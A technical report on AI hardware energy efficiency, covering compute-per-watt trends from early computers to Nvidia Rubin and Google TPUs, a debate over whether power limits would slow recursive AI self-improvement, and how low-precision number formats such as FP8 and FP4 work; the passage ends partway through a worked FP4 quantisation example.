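# Computation per watt in AI: how fast it improves and how far it can relax a power limit

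## What computation per watt measures, and how a power limit constrains AI

Computation per watt is the speed at which a computer does arithmetic divided by the electrical power it draws. It matters for artificial intelligence because building and running AI systems takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, and every operation uses electricity. Training a recent leading model takes around 10²⁶ calculations, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), a guide from the research group Epoch AI. If everyone on Earth did one calculation a second, that would take about 400 million years. Companies do it by running hundreds of thousands of specialised chips at once. By mid-2026, the world's AI computing drew tens of gigawatts, comparable to the peak demand of New York State.

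AI chips have become steadily more efficient, and AI's electricity use has grown anyway. If the supply of electricity stopped growing, further progress would have to come from getting more out of each joule. People who study AI disagree about how much progress that would allow.

### Units

A joule is a quantity of energy. A watt is a rate of using energy, one joule per second, so a 10-watt bulb uses 10 joules every second. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a multiplication or an addition, and FLOP/s is the number of them a machine does each second. Dividing FLOP/s by watts means dividing operations per second by joules per second. The seconds cancel:

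(FLOP/s) ÷ (joules/s) = FLOP per joule

"Computation per watt" and "operations per joule" are therefore the same number. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, reaches up to 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP/s per watt with 16-bit numbers, or 1.4 trillion operations per joule, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). At this rate, 10²⁶ operations would take about 7 × 10¹³ joules, or 20 gigawatt-hours. A real training run on such chips would need several times as much energy, for reasons shown in the next equation.

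### From facility power to useful computation

effective compute per second = (facility power ÷ facility overhead) × rated FLOP per joule × utilisation × algorithmic efficiency

- Facility power is the electricity that the whole data centre draws, in watts.
- Facility overhead is facility power divided by the power of the AI chips alone, about 2.4 in Epoch AI's estimate for one recent design; the difference goes to other processors, networking, cooling and losses.
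- Rated FLOP per joule is a chip's maximum speed divided by its design power, both from the manufacturer's specification sheet.
- Utilisation is the share of that maximum speed that a workload actually uses.
- Algorithmic efficiency is how far each operation goes compared with a base year. A value of 3 means that developers now get from one FLOP what used to take three.

Only the first of these requires more electricity. The others can improve with the same grid connection, though raising the rated computation per watt requires replacing old chips with new ones.

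Suppose a 100-megawatt site has an overhead of 2.5, so its chips get 40 megawatts. At the H100's rating, that supports 5.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation the site delivers about 2.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, and a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes 52 days. If researchers find a training method that gets the same result with half the operations, the run takes 26 days and the site draws no more power.

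Analysts usually calculate the rated figure by dividing a chip's performance by its published thermal design power (TDP), the sustained power that the chip and its cooling are designed for. This assumes that a working chip draws its rated maximum. Epoch AI used TDP in January 2026 to estimate that all the AI chips sold to date would need about 30 gigawatts, and cautioned that actual consumption varies with workload. A chip that draws 80% of its TDP does 1.25 times as much computation per joule as the rated figure implies. The error matters more for an electricity bill than for a limit on capacity, because an operator with a 100-megawatt connection has to plan for all the chips peaking together.

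Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, writes the basic relation as power × time × efficiency = computation, and objects to using manufacturers' peak speeds as a yardstick because they depend on number formats and reporting conventions. Peak speed cancels out of the equation above, however. Rated efficiency is peak speed divided by TDP, and utilisation is achieved speed divided by peak speed, so their product is achieved speed divided by TDP. If a manufacturer doubles the peak speed by quoting a shorter number format, but a real workload runs only 1.5 times as fast at the same TDP, then rated efficiency doubles, utilisation falls by a quarter, and the true efficiency gain is 1.5×. Extrapolating the rated trend while holding utilisation constant will therefore overstate progress.

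Algorithmic efficiency is the hardest factor to measure. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) defines it as the inverse of the training computation needed to reach a given level of capability. By one simple measure, the computation needed to match the prediction error of the 2019 language model GPT-2, it rose by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. But the factor need not be a single number. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) defines the gain from a new method as a function f(C), where the new method needs C/f(C) training operations to match the old method with C operations. When f grows with C, a method that saves a lot of computation in a huge training run may save little in a small one.

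### Doubling times and yearly factors

If a quantity doubles every T years, it grows each year by a factor of 2^(1/T). A doubling time of 2 years gives 1.41× a year, and 1.57 years gives 1.55×. Over a decade, the slower rate yields a 32-fold gain and the faster one about 83-fold. The doubling time is ln 2 divided by the natural logarithm of the yearly factor, so growth of 40% a year means doubling in just over two years. The yearly factor is the nth root of the total gain over n years, so a 700-fold gain in seven years is about 2.5× a year.

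Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that hardware efficiency grows roughly 40% a year and that the power required to train frontier models (the most capable of their time) doubles annually. Multiplying these factors gives growth in raw computing speed of 2 × 1.4 = 2.8× a year. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth of 4–5× a year in training computation, which leaves a factor of 1.4 to 1.8 for other causes, such as longer training runs or shorter number formats. This remaining factor is rough because the figures cover different periods.

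Overhead cannot fall below 1 and utilisation cannot exceed 1, so neither can keep improving for long. In the 100-megawatt example, perfecting both would bring a one-time gain of about 6×. Chips and algorithms have more room to improve. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* speculatively estimates that chip technology could improve by about six more factors of ten, and software by about twelve more factors of ten.

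### The dispute over a power limit

AI systems now do part of the research that goes into better AI systems. If each improvement speeds up the next one enough, progress could keep accelerating, a process often called recursive self-improvement. According to the power-limit argument, the electricity grid would slow this process. More capable AI has so far needed more computation, which takes electricity, and power stations and transmission lines take years to build, however fast software improves.

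Horton (2026), in *AI is going to run out of power*, reports that American AI data centres had about 5 gigawatts of power in 2025 and are projected to have 50 by 2030. Growth at the same pace would require 500 by 2035, more than all the electricity that American customers now buy. An essay in the magazine Nautilus makes a similar case about a hypothetical 100-gigawatt cluster, whose power supply would depend on slow physical work by people.

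In the model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026), developers can deploy a capability only if the infrastructure can supply the computation it requires. In one example with illustrative values, moving from broadly competent AI to far stronger AI multiplies the requirement by 100, while supply grows by about 28% a year. Software progress alone would complete the move in about 12 years. If supply starts at eight times the requirement, it remains sufficient throughout. If it starts at twice the requirement, it falls short partway and the transition takes longer. If it starts at three quarters of the requirement, the shortage delays even the first step. In this model, a physical limit delays the cascade by an amount that depends on the initial ratio of supply to requirement, but leaves the feedback intact.

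The reply is that efficiency lets the cascade run on the power already there. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the formal version, which starts from a standard economic model of research:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the computational efficiency of AI, L is research labour and δ is productivity per researcher. The exponent λ, at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating each other's work, and β for ideas getting harder to find. If AI systems do the research, then L = C × A, where C is the computation available to them: double the efficiency, and twice as much AI labour runs on the same chips. Substituting gives

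dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Even if C is constant, A grows faster than exponentially whenever λ exceeds β. Ord calls this an efficiency explosion, as distinct from an intelligence explosion.

Critics of the reply focus on the model's lack of a separate term for experiments. Researchers have to test ideas by training models, which also uses computation. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through an economist's formula in which thinking and computation only partly substitute for each other. With one choice of the formula's key parameter, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress at most about 30-fold. Even with that limit, a 30-fold speedup on fixed computation would hardly support the view that the grid keeps progress slow.

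Better algorithms might stop helping once computation stops growing. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case, capability = min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training computation. If T is fixed at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing. They also counter that researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected computation to keep growing, and that under a lasting limit they would look for methods that suit the computation they have. Nobody has tested this at the frontier.

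The newsletter Forward Future quotes Anthropic, a leading AI developer, as saying that in the company's fullest scenario, the pace of progress is set by either the supply of computation or "the speed of discovering various efficiencies in algorithmic training or inference."

Electricity supply may not stall at all. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judges that energy will likely not prevent computation from scaling before the end of the decade, and Ostrovsky expects American generation will probably keep up. Horton's warning is mainly about the 2030s, so it conflicts with these forecasts less than the headlines suggest.

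### Three questions that are easy to confuse

- Can an operator do the same task with less energy?
- Can a site do more total computation on fixed power?
- Can developers build a more capable frontier model on fixed power?

Any improvement in chips, facilities or algorithms lowers energy per task, and there is strong evidence that it has fallen. Total consumption can still rise, and Ostrovsky notes that growth in model size has outweighed the savings. Lower energy per task also doesn't imply that the best model has improved. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that reaching 50% on a test could get cheaper every year while the best achievable score stays at 75%.

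Total computation, in the plain sense of FLOP/s, depends on overhead, rated efficiency and utilisation. Algorithms do not enter until one counts effective compute.

Building a more capable frontier model requires the most computation, because extra effective compute has to produce new abilities and the usual relation between the two shows steeply diminishing returns. Lu uses a law in which the reducible part of a model's prediction error shrinks in proportion to C^(−0.063), where C is computation. Doubling computation then cuts that error by about 4%, and halving the error takes about 60,000 times as much computation. Returns look better on benchmarks. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, the slope that Cunningham and colleagues use implies a gain of about 4.5 points per doubling of effective compute. The gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February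 2025, and the later Claude Opus 4.8 is 16 points. Frontier training also competes with other uses of AI for electricity. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that AI's power demand was split roughly equally between training, experiments and inference (running finished models for users). A developer short of power could shift some of it towards training, but would then have less for customers or research.

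### What each kind of evidence can establish

Epoch AI takes the computing performance figures in its hardware database from specification sheets. These sheets are enough to establish the trend in rated efficiency, but they give only an upper bound on efficiency in real work. Low-precision experiments test whether models keep their quality when each number has fewer bits, and so whether users can get the gains that manufacturers advertise, though the results may not carry over to larger models or other tasks. Measured throughput comes closest to delivered efficiency, but each measurement covers only one workload on one system.

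Studies of algorithms compare how much computation different methods need to reach the same performance. Their results apply directly to energy per task, but they apply to the frontier only if the gains continue when computation stops growing. Almost all the data come from years when computation was growing fast.

Electricity records have the same weakness. They show how much power companies used when they could get more, but little about what they would do under a cap. Projections depend heavily on how fast efficiency is assumed to improve. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026) simulates rapid growth in AI services in every scenario, but electricity demand varies with the pace of efficiency improvement. Physical laws limit how efficient hardware can become, but they can't be used to predict when it will reach those limits. Growth calculations can show which assumptions determine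 the outcome, but the accuracy of their results depends on the input values.

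## What chip specifications show: efficiency trends from early computers to current accelerators

In the 1940s a computer used about 100 joules per operation. According to *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the figure fell to microjoules in early personal computers, nanojoules in the Pentium III and picojoules (trillionths of a joule) in the AI chips of the 2010s. Nvidia's B200, released in 2024, is rated at 0.44 picojoules per 16-bit operation. That is about 48 halvings in just under 80 years, or one every 1.6 years. The comparison is loose, because the early machines worked on ten-digit decimal numbers and the B200 figure is for much shorter ones. The average also combines periods in which efficiency improved for different reasons. Until about 2000, much of the gain came from smaller transistors. Since then, a growing share has come from changes in how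 chips use their transistors.

### Why shrinking transistors saved energy

A chip computes by switching transistors on and off. Each switch charges or discharges a small electrical capacitance in the transistor and its wires. One full cycle of charging and discharging uses an energy of

E = C × V²

where C is the capacitance and V is the supply voltage. Smaller transistors and shorter wires have less capacitance. Voltage matters more, because it enters as a square: halving it cuts the energy to a quarter.

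In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out how chips could get denser and faster without getting hotter, which engineers call Dennard scaling. If a manufacturer shrinks every dimension of a transistor by a factor k and lowers the voltage by the same factor, capacitance falls by k and V² by k², so the energy per switch falls by k³. The transistors also switch k times as fast, and k² times as many fit on each square millimetre. Heat per square millimetre is therefore multiplied by k² × k ÷ k³ = 1, so it stays the same. If a new generation of chips arrives every two years with k = 1.4, the energy per switch falls 2.7-fold per generation, or 1.66-fold per year.

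Supply voltages stopped falling in the early 2000s, at around 1 volt, because of leakage current. Each time manufacturers lowered the supply voltage, they also had to lower the threshold voltage at which a transistor turns on. But a transistor with a low threshold never turns off completely, and its leakage current grows roughly tenfold for every 0.1 volt cut from the threshold. With voltage fixed, shrinking a transistor's dimensions by a factor of 1.4 reduces the energy per switch by only a factor of 1.4, or 1.18 per year on the same schedule.

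Engineers can still save energy by lowering a chip's voltage, which also slows it. In *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, described a test chip that runs at 0.46 to 1.05 volts. By the formula above, switching takes about a fifth as much energy at the lowest voltage as at the highest, but the clock slows from 1,760 to 152 megahertz. A company with plenty of chips and little power could run them slowly, but it would need almost twelve times as many to do the same work in the same time.

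Koomey's law comes from a 2011 paper by the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey and colleagues, which found that the efficiency of computers at peak output had doubled about every 1.57 years since the beginning of the computer age, or 1.56× a year. In *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*, Koomey returns to the same data and finds a doubling time of 2.6 years after 2000, or 1.31× a year. He attributes the slowdown to the end of Dennard scaling. Newer figures from the chipmaker AMD, for 2008 to 2016, lay almost exactly on the slower trend.

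*Evolution of Computing Energy Efficiency* (Prieto, Prieto and Escobar, 2024) found much the same for high-performance computers between 2008 and 2023. The best efficiency doubled every 2.29 years, or 1.35× a year. Performance grew faster, doubling every 1.85 years, so power must also have risen, by about 7% a year.

### How matrix units cut the overhead

A conventional processor spends most of its energy on overhead, such as fetching and decoding instructions and fetching the numbers they apply to, rather than on arithmetic. In an example from Dally, an ARM processor core uses 250 picojoules on an instruction to add two 16-bit integers, though the addition itself takes only 0.032 picojoules. Graphics processing units (GPUs), from which most AI chips descend, have less overhead, which Dally puts at 30 picojoules per instruction. But the basic step of a neural network's arithmetic, multiplying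 two 16-bit numbers and adding the result to a running total, takes only 1.5 picojoules, so overhead still uses about 95% of the energy.

A matrix unit does far more arithmetic per instruction. Neural networks mostly multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes n³ multiply-and-add steps but only 2n² input numbers, so the chip can fetch each number once and use it n times. Nvidia introduced its matrix units, called tensor cores, in 2017. According to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026), the first version multiplied two 4 × 4 matrices at a time, which takes 64 multiply-and-add steps, or 128 FLOP.

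Dally puts the arithmetic of a 16-bit matrix instruction at 110 picojoules, with the same 30 of overhead. If one instruction covers those 128 FLOP, the energy per FLOP compares as follows:

| Instruction | Arithmetic (pJ) | Overhead (pJ) | FLOP | Total pJ per FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One multiply-and-add | 1.5 | 30 | 2 | 15.8 |
| Four multiply-and-adds | 6 | 30 | 8 | 4.5 |
| 4 × 4 matrix multiplication | 110 | 30 | 128 | 1.1 |

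The energies are for an old manufacturing process, so only the ratios carry over to current chips. Moving from the top row to the bottom cuts energy by a factor of 14. Cutting overhead further cannot repeat that saving, because overhead is now about a fifth of the total and removing all of it would save only another factor of 1.27.

Google built its own AI chips, tensor processing units (TPUs), around a similar idea. Their matrix units are systolic arrays, which are grids of multipliers that pass numbers directly to their neighbours, so intermediate results don't have to go back to memory. This saves a lot of energy, since in Dally's figures reading one 32-bit number from external memory takes 640 picojoules and multiplying two takes 3.7. The array in the 2017 TPU v2 measured 128 × 128 and did 32,768 operations per clock cycle (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026, *Google's Training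 Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*). The first TPU, announced in 2016, offered 30 times the performance per watt of contemporary GPUs on inference, though part of that gain came from using 8-bit integers.

### Dally's breakdown of a thousandfold gain

Between 2012 and the early 2020s, the peak inference speed of a single Nvidia GPU rose about a thousandfold, from 3.94 trillion operations per second on the K20X to 4,000 trillion on the H100. Dally divides the gain into four factors:

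- about 16× from shorter number formats, which went from 32 bits to 8 (circuits for shorter numbers are smaller)
- about 12.5× from complex instructions, chiefly those for matrix units
- about 2.5× from better manufacturing, as the nominal size of transistors went from 28 to 5 nanometres
- about 2× from sparsity, meaning hardware that skips multiplications by zero.

The factors multiply to exactly 1,000, so Dally presumably rounded them to fit. The sparsity factor applies only if developers alter a model so that at least two of every four consecutive values are zero.

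Only sparsity contributed less than manufacturing. In *Heeding Huang's Law*, an article about the talk on Nvidia's blog, Merritt writes that the previous generation of engineers, by contrast, could rely mostly on the physics of smaller and faster chips. Huang's law, named after Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, is a nickname for the rapid growth in GPU speed on AI tasks.

These factors describe speed, but chips have also come to use more power. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) extends the series to the B200 and reports that it has 5,000 times the speed of the K20X but 1,250 times the efficiency. Power per chip must therefore have risen about fourfold in the 12 years between the two chips.

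A 1,250-fold gain in 12 years is 1.81× a year, which would be much faster than Koomey's law. But this figure counts a 4-bit operation on the B200, with sparsity, as equal to a 32-bit operation on the K20X. In the later talk, Dally credits number formats with about 32× and sparsity with 2×. Removing both leaves a gain of about 20×, or 1.28× a year, and matrix instructions could account for most of that. This estimate is rough because Dally's factors are for speed, and their effects on energy use may differ. Del Sozzo and colleagues object to Huang's law on similar grounds. They consider it implausible that number formats can keep getting shorter, so a trend that includes the shortening is a poor guide to future gains.

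### Growth rates for AI chips, and why they disagree

Three groups have estimated the trend for AI hardware in 16-bit arithmetic. All of them use peak speeds from specification sheets.

Epoch AI's October 2024 estimate that efficiency improves 40% a year applies to leading GPUs and TPUs using their matrix units. The most efficient chip in its comparison was Meta's MTIA, with up to 2.1 trillion FLOP/s per watt, 50% more than the H100. The underlying database had grown to over 180 accelerators by November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page.

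Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, studied 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started up between 2019 and early 2025. They divided the combined peak speed of each system's chips by the power of the entire facility, including cooling, estimating that power where owners had not reported it. Efficiency grew 1.34× a year (90% confidence interval 1.25 to 1.43).

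Del Sozzo and colleagues got the highest estimate, 55.4% a year, or a doubling every 1.57 years, which coincidentally matches the original Koomey's law. They picked Nvidia's best data-centre GPU of each year from 2007 to 2025 and fitted an exponential curve to peak FLOP/s divided by TDP.

Over ten years, 34% annual growth multiplies efficiency by 19, while 55% multiplies it by 80. Most of this gap seems to come from how the studies handle 2016 and 2017. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs had no hardware for 16-bit arithmetic before 2016, so Del Sozzo and colleagues use 32-bit speeds for the earlier chips. From 2017 they use the speed of tensor cores, the chips' matrix units. Their series therefore includes both a change of number format and the introduction of tensor cores, which they say raised 16-bit performance roughly tenfold.

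Their trend implies a gain of about 2,800× over 18 years. If a factor of ten was a one-off, the remaining 280× corresponds to 37% a year, which removes nearly all of the difference from the other two estimates, though this is only a rough correction to a fitted curve. Pilz and colleagues start in 2019, when the leading systems already had tensor cores. Epoch AI fits matrix units as a separate series, so its trend excludes the jump from ordinary units to matrix units.

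Del Sozzo and colleagues justify pooling the two kinds of unit by noting that they compete for space on the same chip. Pooling is reasonable for describing what GPU buyers gained over 18 years, but the separate series is the better guide for projections. Every leading AI chip now has matrix units, so the gain from adding them can't be repeated.

They also argue that Epoch AI's broad sample gives too much weight to chips that few people use. This may explain part of the difference, but restricting the sample to top chips seems to matter little. When they repeat the analysis on all 102 of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, 16-bit efficiency grows at close to the same rate as it does for the best chips of each year.

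Measuring whole facilities doesn't explain the lower figure of Pilz and colleagues either. They estimate that cooling and power delivery improved by less than 5% a year over the period, which raises the growth rate of facility efficiency. Their power model also assumes a fixed ratio between the AI chips and the rest of the computing equipment, so the series mostly tracks the chips where they had to estimate power.

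Efficiency has probably grown more slowly for general supercomputers mainly because of the number format. Rankings of these machines use 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations need but AI does not. Among Nvidia's top GPUs, 64-bit speed grew 41% a year and TDP about 9%, so 64-bit efficiency grew around 30% a year, a little below the 35% that Prieto and colleagues found.

| Source | Machines | Period | Arithmetic | Efficiency growth per year |
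|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koomey's law (2011) | computers of all kinds | from the 1940s | mixed | 1.56× |
| Koomey, re-analysis | the same data | after 2000 | mixed | 1.31× |
| Prieto and colleagues | high-performance computers | 2008–2023 | 64-bit | 1.35× |
| Epoch AI | leading GPUs and TPUs | to 2024 | 16-bit, matrix units only | 1.40× |
| Pilz and colleagues | ten fastest AI supercomputers | 2019–2025 | 16-bit | 1.34× |
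| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia's top GPU each year | 2007–2025 | 32-bit, then 16-bit | 1.55× |

All the AI figures share two weaknesses. Nvidia calculates peak speeds at the boost clock, which a chip can hold only for a limited time before it exceeds its TDP and has to slow down. The figures also measure arithmetic, which has improved faster than anything else on the specification sheet. In Del Sozzo and colleagues' series, memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip can read its external memory) per watt grew only 19% a year. Tasks that spend their time waiting for memory will have gained much less than the table suggests.

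### Two worked examples

*To Store or To Regenerate?* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates the energy that Nvidia's GPUs need for a trillion 16-bit operations (one TFLOP) by dividing each chip's thermal design power (TDP) by its peak speed. The P100 of 2016 needs 14.14 joules, the A100 of 2020 needs 1.28 and the B200 of 2024 needs 0.44.

- From P100 to A100: 14.14 ÷ 1.28 = 11×, and the fourth root is 1.82× a year.
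- From A100 to B200: 1.28 ÷ 0.44 = 2.9×, and the fourth root is 1.31× a year.
- Over all eight years: 32×, or 1.54× a year.

The average of 1.54× does not fit either half of the period. It was too low for 2016 to 2020, and it would be a bad forecast for 2024 onwards.

The jump came in 2017 with the V100, whose tensor cores reached 125 trillion FLOP/s at 300 watts, or 2.4 joules per TFLOP. Efficiency rose almost sixfold from the P100 in a single generation. It rose another 5.4× in the seven years from the V100 to the B200, or 1.27× a year.

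Zheng and colleagues fitted a curve to a larger set of GPUs and found that energy per TFLOP fell 31% a year, which means efficiency grew 1.45× a year (1 ÷ 0.69). When they used the shortest format each chip supports, energy per TFLOP fell 42% a year and efficiency grew 1.72×. Here too, the faster rate can continue only if formats keep getting shorter.

Google's TPUs provide a cleaner test, because the TPU v2 already had matrix units in 2017. Jouppi and colleagues report that peak performance per watt of TDP rose 29.3-fold, or 1.53× a year, from the TPU v2 to Ironwood, Google's 2025 chip. But they use Ironwood's speed in FP8, an 8-bit format, and the TPU v2's in BF16, a 16-bit one. Ironwood does 4,614 trillion FLOP/s in FP8 and exactly half that in BF16, so the gain at constant precision is about 14.7×. Over eight years, that is 1.40× a year, the same as Epoch AI's trend.

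TPU efficiency has improved unevenly. In the six years from the TPU v2 to the TPU v5p, performance per watt grew 1.32× a year, with almost no progress between the v4 and the v5p. Two years later, Ironwood's peak efficiency was 2.8× the v5p's at BF16, or 5.6× counting FP8. Google measured a gain of about 3.7× on working machines. A trend based on only one or two generations of chips can therefore be far too high or too low.

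### Do current chips keep up?

In 2025 Nvidia followed the B200 with the B300. Nvidia lists the same dense (without sparsity) 16-bit speed for both, 2,250 trillion FLOP/s per GPU. Del Sozzo and colleagues put the B300's TDP at 1,100 watts, about 10% more than the B200's, so its 16-bit efficiency fell slightly. Its dense 4-bit speed rose by half, while its 64-bit speed fell from 296 trillion to 10 trillion FLOP/s per eight GPUs. Designers are evidently moving chip area from long number formats to short ones.

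AMD's competing chip, the MI355X, has 1.12 times the 16-bit speed of the B300 and 1.27 times the TDP, which makes it about 12% less efficient. AMD's newer MI455X reaches 40 PFLOP/s, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time*, but that is a 4-bit figure, so it can't be used to extend a 16-bit trend.

Rubin, Nvidia's newest GPU, is now in full production. It does 4 PFLOP/s in dense BF16 and 17.5 PFLOP/s in dense FP8. Its power draw is less certain. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct*, Nvidia raised it from 1,800 to 2,300 watts. The published speeds could apply to either figure, so the ranges below cover both.

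| Nvidia GPU | Year | Joules per TFLOP, 16-bit | Joules per TFLOP, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 1.28 | no FP8 support |
| H100 | 2022 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| B200 | 2024 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| B300 | 2025 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 0.45–0.58 | 0.10–0.13 |

At 16 bits, Rubin is no more efficient than the B200 and may be worse. At 8 bits it is 1.7 to 2.2 times as efficient after two years, or about 1.3× to 1.5× a year. FP8 runs more than four times as fast as BF16 on Rubin, compared with twice as fast on the H100.

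Official figures for complete servers avoid the doubt about the chip's power. NVIDIA's *DGX Rubin NVL8* page lists a server with eight Rubin GPUs at about 24 kilowatts. Dally's 2023 talk gives 11.3 kilowatts for the equivalent server with eight H100s. In dense BF16, the new server performs 32 PFLOP/s and the old one 8, so FLOP/s per watt rose by a factor of 1.9 in four years, or 1.17× a year. In dense FP8, the speeds are 140 and 16 PFLOP/s, so efficiency rose by a factor of 4.1, or 1.42× a year. Efficiency rose more for the servers than for the chips because equipment other than the GPUs now takes a smaller share of the server's power.

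NVIDIA also publishes a specification for an entire 100-megawatt facility with 40,000 Rubin GPUs and a combined 160,000 PFLOP/s in dense BF16, or 1.6 trillion FLOP/s per watt. Colossus, the H100-based site that led the list of Pilz and colleagues in March 2025, had about 0.67 trillion. Over the four years between the two GPU generations, that is an improvement of 1.24× a year. This rate is probably too high, because the specification allows only 2.5 kilowatts of facility power per GPU, whereas the eight-GPU server draws 3 kilowatts per GPU before cooling. NVIDIA presumably assumes that the GPUs will not all run at full power at the same time.

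Google announced its eighth-generation TPUs, the 8t for training and the 8i for inference, in April 2026 in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026). Google says both have twice the performance per watt of Ironwood, according to ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps*. Whether that would hold at constant precision depends on the chip. Heise's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* lists 11,600 PFLOP/s in FP8 for a group of 1,152 TPU 8i chips, or 10.1 PFLOP/s per chip, compared with 4.6 for Ironwood. The 8i could therefore draw about 10% more power than Ironwood and still have twice its FP8 efficiency.

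The 8t's peak of 12.6 PFLOP/s is in FP4, a 4-bit format. Halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed, so its FP8 peak may be about 6.3 PFLOP/s, only 1.4 times Ironwood's. Much of a doubling in this chip's performance per watt could therefore come from the shorter format.

Since the H100, Nvidia's efficiency at 16 bits has improved by between 1.05× and 1.25× a year, which is below even the slower rate that began after 2017. At 8 bits, efficiency has kept up that post-2017 rate, improving by roughly 1.3× to 1.4× a year. The 8-bit rate is more relevant if developers can do most of their training and inference in FP8, because chip designers now focus on that format. But it may overstate the long-run trend, as the rate in the tensor-core years did, because part of the recent gain came from giving FP8 a larger share of the chip, and that share has a limit.

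## What low-precision experiments show: how many bits AI arithmetic needs

Since the H100, Nvidia's chips have become more efficient mainly by computing faster with shorter numbers. This helps only if AI models still work when each number has 8 bits, or 4. Developers now routinely train large models in 8 bits. They have also trained a few in 4 bits, with a small loss of quality. The evidence on using fewer than 4 bits is discouraging.

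### How a floating-point number uses its bits

A floating-point number is scientific notation in binary. One bit holds the sign, a group of bits holds an exponent, and the rest hold a fraction:

value = ± 1.fraction × 2^exponent

For example, 6.5 is 1.625 × 2². The exponent bits determine the range of values the format can hold, and the fraction bits determine how finely values are spaced within that range.

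| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| FP8 (E4M3 version) | 4 | 3 | 448 |
| FP8 (E5M2 version) | 5 | 2 | 57,344 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 2 | 1 | 6 |

Google's engineers created BF16 for the TPU v2 because they had found that neural networks need range more than precision, according to Jouppi and colleagues. BF16 was the first format with more exponent bits than fraction bits. Training uses signals called gradients to adjust each of the model's parameters, and many gradients are tiny. If a gradient falls below the format's range, it becomes zero and its information is lost. Small rounding errors do less harm, because they tend to average out over thousands of additions. Experiments in *Scaling Laws for Floating-Point Quantization Training* (2025) later confirmed that an exponent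 bit contributes slightly more to model quality than a fraction bit.

### Why shorter numbers take less energy

A multiplier works like long multiplication, combining every bit of one fraction with every bit of the other. Its size and energy use therefore grow roughly with the square of the fraction's length. The fraction, including its leading 1, is 24 bits long in FP32, 8 in BF16 and 2 in FP4, so one multiplication takes 576, 64 or 4 one-bit products, respectively. The energy used to store and move a number grows only in proportion to its total number of bits.

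The best-known measurements, for chips with 45-nanometre transistors, come from a 2014 lecture by Mark Horowitz of Stanford University. Multiplying two 32-bit integers took 3.1 picojoules and multiplying two 8-bit integers took 0.2, a ratio of 15.5, close to the 16 that the square rule predicts. Multiplying floating-point numbers took 3.7 picojoules at 32 bits and 1.1 at 16. That ratio is 3.4 rather than the predicted 4.8 because the circuit also handles exponents and rounding. Floating-point additions took 0.9 picojoules at 32 bits and 0.4 at 16. Current chips use far less energy for all these operations.

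Halving the number of bits usually doubles the rated speed, but the gain is sometimes smaller or larger. On Nvidia's GB200, which uses B200 GPUs, 8-bit arithmetic runs twice as fast as BF16 and 4-bit runs four times as fast, but 6-bit is no faster than 8-bit. On Google's TPU v5p, 8-bit arithmetic is no faster than BF16. On Nvidia's GB300, which uses B300 GPUs, 4-bit arithmetic runs about three times as fast as 8-bit, because Nvidia sped up the 4-bit circuits but not the 8-bit ones.

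### Four-bit arithmetic, step by step

FP4 can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives. Converting numbers to such a short format is called quantisation. To cover the range that a model needs, chips group numbers into blocks and store a shared scale factor for each block. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), a study by Nvidia, describes the two main formats:

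- MXFP4, an open industry standard, uses blocks of 32 numbers. The scale factor takes 8 bits and must be a power of two.
- NVFP4, Nvidia's own format, uses blocks of 16. The scale factor is an FP8 number, which can take values between powers of two, and a further FP32 factor covers the whole array.

With the block scales included, MXFP4 takes 4.25 bits per number and NVFP4 takes 4.5.

Suppose a block contains 3.3, −2.2, 0.8 and 0.3. A real block would be longer, and this example leaves out the FP32 factor. The largest value should land on 6, the top of the FP4 range, so the ideal scale is 3.3 ÷ 6 = 0.55. MXFP4 has to round this up to 1, the next power of two. NVFP4 can use 0.5625, the nearest FP8 value. The chip then divides each number by the scale and rounds the result to the nearest FP4 value. Multiplying that value by the scale gives an approximation of the original number.

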